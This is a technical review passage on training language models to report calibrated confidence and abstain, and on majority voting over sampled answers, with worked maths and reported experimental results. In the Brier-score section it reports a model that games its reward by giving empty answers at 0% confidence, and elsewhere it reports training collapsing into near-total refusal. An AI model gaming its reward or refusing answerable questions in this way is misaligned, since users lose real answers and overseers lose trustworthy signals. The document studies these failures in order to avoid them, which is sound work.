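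| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |

When fine-tuning came first, AWA-RL gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than r = 0, and about 2 fewer correct ones. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.15. It also gave 4 more correct answers than the fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of wrong ones. The setting γ = 0.2 was the best of several that Zhang, Fan and colleagues compared on these same test sets, so the advantage over a fixed reward may be smaller on new questions.

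## Training a confidence estimate and abstaining below a threshold

A developer can train the model to answer every question and report a probability c that its answer is right, instead of rewarding it for abstaining. Once the model is in use, software outside the model abstains if c is below a threshold and shows the answer otherwise.

One such model can be used with several error penalties. If it reports 80% confidence, the software should show the answer at a penalty of 1 or 3, where the thresholds are 50% and 75%, and withhold it at a penalty of 9, where the threshold is 90%. Switching between these penalties only requires changing the threshold, whereas a ternary reward fixes the penalty during training. But the reported confidence has to be calibrated. If answers reported at 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, showing them at a penalty of 3 loses 0.6 points per answer on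 average.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest reports

The training reward should be highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. Rewarding reports for being close to the outcome, with 1 − |Y − c|, does not achieve this. Here c is the reported confidence, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p is the true chance of being right, the average reward is 1 − p + c(2p − 1). When p is above 50%, this increases with c, so a model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest average reward by reporting 100%.

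Squaring the difference fixes this. The result is a form of the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts:

score = 1 − (Y − c)²

The answer is right with probability p, for a score of 1 − (1 − c)², and wrong with probability 1 − p, for a score of 1 − c². The average is therefore

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the reported confidence c, and it is smallest when c = p. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.79 on average if it reports 70%, 0.75 if it reports 50% and 0.70 if it reports 100%. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if reporting the true probability is the only way to get the highest average score.

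### Why the model also needs a reward for being right

A calibrated model's confidence c equals its probability p of being right, so its average Brier score, where higher is better, is 1 − p(1 − p). This average is lowest at p = 50% and reaches 1 at both 0% and 100%. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 0.76, but it could score 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Che and colleagues point out that the slope of the average, 2p − 1, is negative whenever p is below 50%. On hard questions, training would therefore make the model's answers less accurate while keeping its confidence calibrated.

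In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to 0% and its calibration became perfect, because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

Adding α points for a correct answer fixes this. A calibrated model's average score is then αp + 1 − p(1 − p), which has slope α − 1 + 2p in p. The table shows this average for four values of α.

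| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 0.5, a model that is right a quarter of the time scores less than one that is always wrong. With α = 1, being right more often raises the score, but only slightly on the hardest questions, and not at all if the model keeps reporting 0% confidence. In that case a right answer earns 1 point for correctness and 0 for the confidence report, while a wrong answer earns 0 and 1. Che and colleagues therefore recommend setting α above 1, and use 2 in their experiments.

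This repair does not work for the logarithmic score, which gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The score has no lower limit, and no fixed correctness reward outweighs it when p is close to zero. Damani and colleagues tried it with α = 1 on a toy task in which a model had to guess the next draw from a five-way lottery after seeing at most five draws. The model soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it made real guesses and got 34% right. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse, but accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower than with the Brier score.

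The reward with α = 1 also follows from the threshold rule. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which makes t the correctness threshold. They assume that the software shows the answer whenever c is at least t, and average the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A correct answer then earns 2c − c² on average and a wrong one −c², which are the values of Y − (Y − c)². This reward therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, with equal weight on each.

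### RLCR

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward Y − (Y − c)², which is the α = 1 case without the constant. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model had to notice when information was missing. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The updates did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

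The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. "Other tasks" are five or six question sets from outside the training domain.

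| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on HotpotQA** | | | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
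| **Trained on mathematics** | | | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary RL and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

In the training domain, RLCR lowered accuracy by at most a percentage point and greatly reduced calibration error. After ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence was close to 100% for almost every answer, so no threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When asked in SimpleQA who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, both models made up a winner, but the ordinary model's stated confidence was 100% and the RLCR model's was 25%. Any threshold above 25% would have made the RLCR model abstain.

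The averages for other tasks combine very different results. On SimpleQA as a whole, the RLCR models answered 12% of questions correctly, and their AUROC was 0.60 after training on HotpotQA and 0.52 after training on mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the HotpotQA model got 91% right but had a calibration error of 0.30. With so few wrong answers, most of that error must be underconfidence, so a strict threshold would have withheld many correct answers. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had a calibration error of only 0.09 on the same test, because constant high confidence is well calibrated when most answers are right.

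The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR also improved calibration in other models, but with a smaller gain in telling right answers from wrong ones. With OLMo-2 7B, it reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09, while AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. With Qwen3-8B, the error fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Abstention depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures and good calibration alone doesn't ensure.

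### Letting the user set the threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues, at ByteDance, wanted one model that would adapt to the risk each user accepts. They first tried putting the threshold in the prompt. For each training question, they drew a threshold at random, told the model the resulting penalty, and used that penalty in the reward. This failed much as it had for Mohamadi and colleagues. The abstention rate hardly depended on the stated threshold, and the model declined too often even at a threshold of zero, where it should always answer.

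Wu, Liu and colleagues blame noisy training. Group normalisation, which their training algorithm normally includes, may also have contributed by weakening the penalty's effect. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes RLEC, a method for training a model to follow thresholds stated in the prompt. This would make an external rule unnecessary.

Their second approach trains the model to state its confidence and applies the threshold afterwards. The main version uses the same reward as RLCR. They also tried a confidence estimate that doesn't require the model to state one. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward a response will earn. If the reward depends only on correctness, that prediction can serve as an estimate of the probability that the response is correct.

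Qwen3-4B was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy and the share of responses that a 50% threshold handled correctly. A response counts as handled correctly if a right answer is shown or a wrong one is withheld. These figures give only a limit on selective risk, not its exact value.

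| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Selective risk at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | at least 69% |
| Ordinary RL | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | at least 63% |
| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | at most 36% |
| Critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | at most 34% |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | at most 29% |

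Training the confidence report cut selective risk by at least 27 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, without lowering accuracy. The small model also ranked its own answers better than GPT-5 ranked its own, though GPT-5 had no special training for this test and answered far more questions correctly. Wrong answers fell quickly as the threshold rose. At nearly every threshold t, the share of shown answers that were right exceeded t, as a user would expect.

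The ability to estimate confidence transferred only partly from mathematics to factual questions. On SimpleQA, training the model to state its confidence raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and reduced its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge, and compare the result with those of much larger models. But this model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so reporting 0% confidence every time would have given a calibration error of about 0.06. With a 50% threshold, the system would still have shown 40–52% of the model's answers, and at least 89% of those would have been wrong. The critic transferred less well, with a calibration error of 0.67.

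### Marking doubtful steps

A model can also estimate its confidence in separate parts of an answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues had the model divide its final solution into steps and give each step a confidence estimate and a short reason for any doubt. The user sees the whole solution, with the steps below the threshold highlighted. Deleting those steps would often make the rest impossible to follow, since later steps in a proof depend on earlier ones.

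The training data recorded only whether the final answer was right, so the researchers had to combine the step confidences into one number for the reward. They first multiplied the confidences. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, which may be a fair estimate for the whole solution even though every step looks fairly safe. Their other method takes the lowest step confidence, so the model can reach 11% only by giving 11% to at least one step, which encourages it to find the weakest one.

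GPT-5 judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME. The minimum had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 for the untrained model. The flags were still of limited use, since at a threshold of 50% the best model correctly presented or flagged 62% of its steps, compared with 54% if it had flagged nothing. The critic couldn't help here because it predicts whether the final answer will be right. Its estimate fell when the model noticed a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

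### Avoiding the collapse into refusal

Che and colleagues recommend confidence reports mainly because they avoid the collapse that abstention rewards can cause. With abstention rewards, the gradient that moves a model towards answering or abstaining shrinks as the model approaches complete refusal. With a confidence report, the slope of the average Brier score is 2(p − c), where p is the true probability that the answer is right and c is the reported confidence, so training corrects a report more strongly the further it is from the true probability. The model also keeps answering throughout training, so it keeps getting feedback on which answers are right.

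In Che and colleagues' simulation with a penalty of 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the trained confidence reports earned 97% of the highest possible score, while the abstention reward led to complete refusal. This result depends on using a score that corrects reports over the whole range. When they made the Brier reward constant for all reports below the threshold, the true probability still earned the highest average score, but some other reports now tied with it. Training could no longer correct reports in that range, and performance was the same or worse in every test.

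They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of hard and easy questions that had made it refuse almost everything, this time with α = 2. They estimated its confidence with a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations. With a threshold of 82%, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to 78–81% across three runs. Accuracy, which appears to count withheld answers as misses, rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%.

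The results differ greatly from those with the abstention reward, even though the questions were the same. However, the model never stated its confidence in words, so these runs don't show that stated confidence would work as well. The probe also seems to have been the main limitation at the smaller size. It initially accepted fewer than half of a set of questions that the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

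### Training only for accuracy

If the threshold is applied outside the model, the model itself may not need confidence training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in their October 2026 paper with a method called TAPS ("train for accuracy, then post-hoc select"). They first trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which encourages it to guess. They then used a separate confidence estimator to choose which answers to withhold.

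The idea came from the finding that TruthRL outperformed a filter on the original model because it gave better answers. Ordinary accuracy training might improve the answers just as much.

They compared four estimators, including a probe that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. For each abstention-trained model, they set the threshold so that TAPS answered the same share of questions as that model. The table shows average selective risk over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. UCPO is a recent reinforcement learning method that varies the reward for abstaining during training.

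| | Abstention-trained model | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, r = 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, r = −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO. It led TruthRL by an average of only 1.5 percentage points and won 17 of 27 comparisons. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, where TAPS was 5 points better; on the other two models it averaged 0.3 points worse. It is therefore safer to conclude that TAPS roughly matches TruthRL, with the advantage that an operator can change coverage at any time, whereas TruthRL would need a new training run for each setting.

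Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4–5.9 percentage points but often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe weakened less because Zhang, Wang and colleagues refitted it after training. Even with weaker signals, the higher accuracy usually improved the trade-off between coverage and selective risk.

The probe requires access to the model's activations and a set of responses already marked right or wrong. The comparison tested only how well the estimator ranks answers, because the threshold was set so that the model answered a given share of questions. An operator who starts from a penalty for wrong answers needs either calibrated probabilities or labelled questions for finding the right threshold.

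Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained with RLCR could supply the confidence instead, but did not test one. The closest evidence comes from Damani and colleagues' classifier, which also judged the answers of a model trained only for accuracy. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did on mathematics (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67), but worse on other tasks. A separate estimator may therefore be the better choice when an operator has a set of labelled questions like those users will ask.

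### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

A model that has argued its way to an answer may report high confidence because it has settled on that answer, whether or not it is right. Che and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They cite *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated confidence follows commitment to an answer more closely than correctness.

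Calibration training addresses this directly, because a model loses reward when it confidently commits to a wrong answer. It seems to help considerably in the training domain. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and, in Wu, Liu and colleagues' experiment, from 0.79 to 0.90 on hard mathematics. AUROC after training would be close to 0.5 if the reports still reflected only commitment unrelated to correctness.

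Damani and colleagues ran another test that bears on the objection. They sampled several responses to a question and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 1. A model that believes whatever it has just concluded would give every answer high confidence, and the total would exceed 1. For RLCR, the totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. They exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks, but by less than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

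The objection therefore still applies outside the training domain, especially to obscure facts. On SimpleQA, stated confidence after calibration training had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.70 in these experiments, far too low to make a 4- or 7-billion-parameter model safe to rely on. Larger models may do better, since GPT-5 reached 0.84 on the same questions when simply asked for its confidence. None of these studies measured commitment separately from correctness, so they can't show how much of the remaining error commitment explains. Che and colleagues' own runs don't settle this question either, because they read confidence from the model's activations.

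## Majority voting over sampled answers

Majority voting works without further training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method in three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Sample several responses to the same question at a temperature above zero.
3. Take the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

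If a₁, …, aₘ are the final answers in m samples, the method returns

the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum is just the number of votes for a.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that different correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. They drew 40 samples per question and compared the majority answer with a single response at a temperature of zero. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, voting raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. PaLM is long out of date, but the method is still widely used.

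The software has to recognise when two answers are the same. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) notes that this requirement limits voting on open-ended tasks, where two samples rarely use the same words.

### When more votes help

Each sample is a random draw from the answers the model might give. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the model's most probable answer eventually wins. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance of a correct answer getting more votes than a wrong one tends to 1 if the correct answer is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to 1/2 if the two are equally probable. With enough samples, voting therefore helps only on questions where the model's most probable answer is right.

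Voting can improve accuracy even when the correct answer has far less than half the probability, as long as it is the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. If ties are broken at random, a vote among three samples is right 47% of the time, and a vote among five is right 60% of the time. Accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

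If the correct answer still has a probability of 40% but a single wrong answer has 45%, a large vote will almost always return the wrong answer, even though the model is as accurate as before on any one sample. The correct answer's chance of winning falls slowly as votes are added because the two probabilities are close. It is about 37% with 40 votes and about 4% with 1,000.

If a question has only two possible answers, the chance that a vote of n samples is right, for odd n, is

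Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where p is the chance that one sample is right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With p = 0.6 and three votes, this gives 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%. With p = 0.4, it gives 35.2%. Voting thus amplifies whichever answer the model already favours.

Most tests contain both kinds of question. The table shows a test in which the model has an 80% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. Each question again has two possible answers.

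| Votes | Easy questions (p = 0.8) | Hard questions (p = 0.4) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 62% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 7 | 97% | 29% | 63% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 21% | 60% |
| 101 | about 100% | 2% | 51% |

Accuracy peaks at five votes and then falls towards 50%. By then, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to rise, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) identified this pattern and attributed it to the mixture of easy and hard questions. A developer who tests a few small numbers of votes and sees accuracy rise can't assume it will keep rising.

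### Independent samples and shared errors

The two-answer formula is the basis of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group whose members vote independently between two options, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls toward zero.

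A language model's sampled answers to any one question are independent, because the software draws each response with fresh random numbers and no response affects another. The theorem therefore applies to each question separately, with p as the model's accuracy on that question.

The formula doesn't apply to the average accuracy on a whole test. The model in the table is 60% accurate overall, and the formula with p = 0.6 would predict 68% at five votes and about 98% at 101, but the actual figures are 63% and 51%. Across the whole test, the samples' errors are correlated. A single sample is wrong 40% of the time, but when it is wrong, a second sample for the same question is wrong 50% of the time, because the question is more likely to be hard.

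These shared errors come from the weights, which are the same for every sample. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three Gemini responses scored 77.4% on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.5% for an ordinary single call. When Gemini got a question wrong, at least two of the three responses often contained the same misreading, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

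Polling different models should make the votes less alike, but models can share misconceptions too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

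On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right, which the study takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about 99% of the time. The vote also did poorly partly because each of the weaker models had as many votes as the best one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reached a similar result in competition mathematics. Using another model's reasoning to override the vote could improve a weaker model, but showed no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

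### How often wrong answers coincide

Two models can have the same accuracy on a question and yet get different results from voting, depending on how concentrated their errors are. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a preprint from September, measures this with the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples for one question are the same:

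C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that gave the wrong answer a, and the sum runs over all the wrong answers. The index needs at least two wrong samples.

Suppose three of eight samples give the correct answer, 12, in each of three cases. In the first, the other five give 10, 11, 14, 15 and 18, so the index is 0 and the correct answer wins with three votes. In the second, two give 10, two give 15 and one gives 18, so the index is (2 + 2)/20 = 0.2 and the correct answer still wins. In the third, four give 15 and one gives 18, so the index is 12/20 = 0.6 and the vote returns 15.

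Althoubi used the index to test how reasoning before answering affects a model's errors. The test used Qwen3 because its reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the weights, whereas separate reasoning and ordinary models usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes on 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with short numerical answers. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, with four and ten options per question respectively.

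In the table, a question counts as mostly wrong if fewer than half of its eight samples were correct. Each cell gives the result with reasoning off, then on.

| | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
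| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133, but the average share of questions with mostly wrong answers fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

Althoubi also compared only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers, because reasoning might leave only the hardest questions wrong, and errors on those might coincide more in either mode. The index was higher with reasoning on in all nine remaining comparisons, with a median rise of 0.124. Althoubi dropped the tenth, AMC with the larger model, because it had only seven such questions, though it had shown by far the largest rise in the full comparison.

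The case rests on the consistent direction of the results, since several individual differences are small enough to be chance. If reasoning had no effect, ten independent comparisons would all show more coincidence only about once in 1,000 times, but these comparisons aren't fully independent because they reuse the same two models. Four other models from two families broadly fit the pattern, although reasoning and ordinary models separated completely only on MATH-500.

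### Why voting helped about as much with reasoning on

If errors coincide more often, voting should correct fewer of them. The MATH-500 accuracy figures seem at first to confirm this. With reasoning off, voting over eight answers raised the smaller model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4%. With reasoning on, it raised accuracy only from 94.8% to 96.4%.

But a model that is already 94.8% accurate has much less room to improve. Voting removed almost the same proportion of errors with reasoning off (32%) as with it on (31%). For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 29%.

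Most of the benefit of majority voting comes from questions that a model usually gets right, where it hardly matters whether the wrong answers agree. If six of eight samples are correct, a single sample is wrong a quarter of the time, but the vote is right even if the two wrong answers match. Agreement among wrong answers matters when correct samples are in the minority, because they can then win only if the wrong samples are spread across different answers. There were far fewer of these questions when the model used reasoning.

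Voting did worse with reasoning on for questions where one to three of the eight samples were correct. With the smaller model, it returned the correct answer to 6.7% of these questions with reasoning on and 13.0% with reasoning off. With the larger model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Althoubi argues that having fewer questions with mostly wrong samples roughly offsets this loss. The loss is uncertain, because there were few such questions and a similar difference across all eight models could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

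The results outside MATH-500 also give no reason to stop using votes with reasoning models. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting removed 16% of the four reasoning models' errors and 9% of the four ordinary models' errors. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by confidence, but this did not reliably improve on a plain majority vote.

### Voting on questions that are mostly too hard

Small models get most of GPQA-Diamond's 198 graduate-level science questions wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A majority vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

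Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model is right 20% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer more often. On the other four, it is right 60% of the time. With one sample per question, it scores 36% on average. A majority vote over very many samples gets the six questions wrong and the four right, which raises the score to 40% even though accuracy falls on six of the ten questions.

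On a question with four options, voting can also raise accuracy by more than it can lower it. If a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the correct answer's probability is below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by less than 50 points. If the correct answer is the most probable, its probability can be just over 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

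The share of questions that voting makes worse is therefore a poor guide to whether voting is worthwhile. It mainly measures how often the model favours a wrong answer but sometimes gives the right one. On hard questions, a single sample can be right by luck, and voting discards lucky correct answers as well as unlucky wrong ones. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the correct answers it lost through voting were probably lucky.

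Qwen's overall gain from voting is uncertain because it came entirely from the 47 questions Bahuguna used to form hypotheses, which were easier than the 151 used to test them. On the test questions, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. The main finding did hold up there, since voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 60.3% of the test questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. If someone with the answer key picked the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, accuracy would reach 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna tried to choose the number without the answer key, using either agreement among the first few samples or the model's uncertainty about each token. Neither method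 did noticeably better than always using 64 votes.

### Mathematics, multiple choice and factual recall

Voting suits mathematics problems with short answers. Software can easily compare two numbers, and errors tend to scatter because there are many ways to be wrong. With reasoning off, the collision index in Althoubi's experiment was between 0.10 and 0.38 on the three mathematics sets. The model also often can solve a problem but slips in some attempts, and those are the errors that voting can remove.

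Multiple-choice answers are even easier to compare, but errors can spread over only a few wrong options. If a model's errors on a four-option question were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the collision index would be 0.33. On GPQA-Diamond, it was at least 0.61 in every condition, so most errors usually fell on one wrong option. GPQA's question writers deliberately make the wrong options plausible, which probably contributes to this concentration. Voting still raised accuracy on these questions by an average of 5.3 percentage points for Althoubi's reasoning models and 3.5 for the others.

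Voting changes little when a model gives nearly the same response each time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on questions about legal documents. Three-way votes over repeated, identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, at three times the cost. Combining responses from three different test conditions raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points, but a test on 93 further questions did not establish a benefit.

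*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested majority voting on factual recall, with 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples per question. Five reasoning models answered 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric without access to outside sources. Voting hardly changed accuracy for most of them. GPT-5-mini gained about 1 percentage point on SimpleQA from five votes and nothing more from additional votes. The largest gain on SimpleQA was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it took 15 times the computation.

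Majority voting over 15 samples made wrong answers rarer for every model, cutting them by 8 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The table shows what the vote returned on questions where a single sample was wrong but the vote was not.

| | SimpleQA: abstained | SimpleQA: correct | FACTS: abstained | FACTS: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 26% | 86% | 15% |
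| o3-mini | 80% | 20% | 87% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 3% | 99% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93% | 7% | 99% | 1% |

Most of the reduction came from abstaining. "I don't know" can win a vote like any other answer, and it has an advantage when the model is guessing because the wrong guesses are split among many answers. If a model abstains 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong dates 10% of the time, a single response is wrong 70% of the time, but a vote over many samples will almost always produce an abstention. The table leaves out questions on which the vote replaced a correct answer with a wrong one or an abstention. Since overall accuracy barely changed, these losses must have offset most of the corrections.

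Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why voting adds so little here. Every sample comes from the same trained model, so the samples together can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model does. If the model's information about the answer is I and there are m equally likely answers, then for any number of samples

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m

For a birthday that the model has never seen, I is zero and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 88%. This bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, but it holds for any number of samples and any way of combining them.

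Voting can still recover the right answer when the model gives it rarely but more often than any other. If the model gives the right birthday 5% of the time and each of the other 364 dates about 0.26% of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always pick the right date, even though a single answer is wrong 95% of the time. The flat accuracy on SimpleQA suggests that this situation is uncommon, or at least that 15 samples are too few to exploit it. Failures like those in Kalai and colleagues' examples are more common. In those cases, a vote would pick more or less at random among several different birthdays, or return a miscount of Ds that the model repeats.

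### The cost of sampling

Voting over eight responses takes about eight times as much computation as generating one, and reasoning may be a better use of that computation. In Althoubi's experiment on MATH-500, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off averaged 1,200 tokens per response, so a vote of eight took about 9,600 tokens and was 89.4% accurate. A single response with reasoning on took about 5,300 tokens and was 94.8% accurate. The pattern was the same for the larger model. At least in mathematics, voting is therefore more attractive as an addition to reasoning than as a substitute for it, although voting over eight reasoning responses took about 42,000 tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

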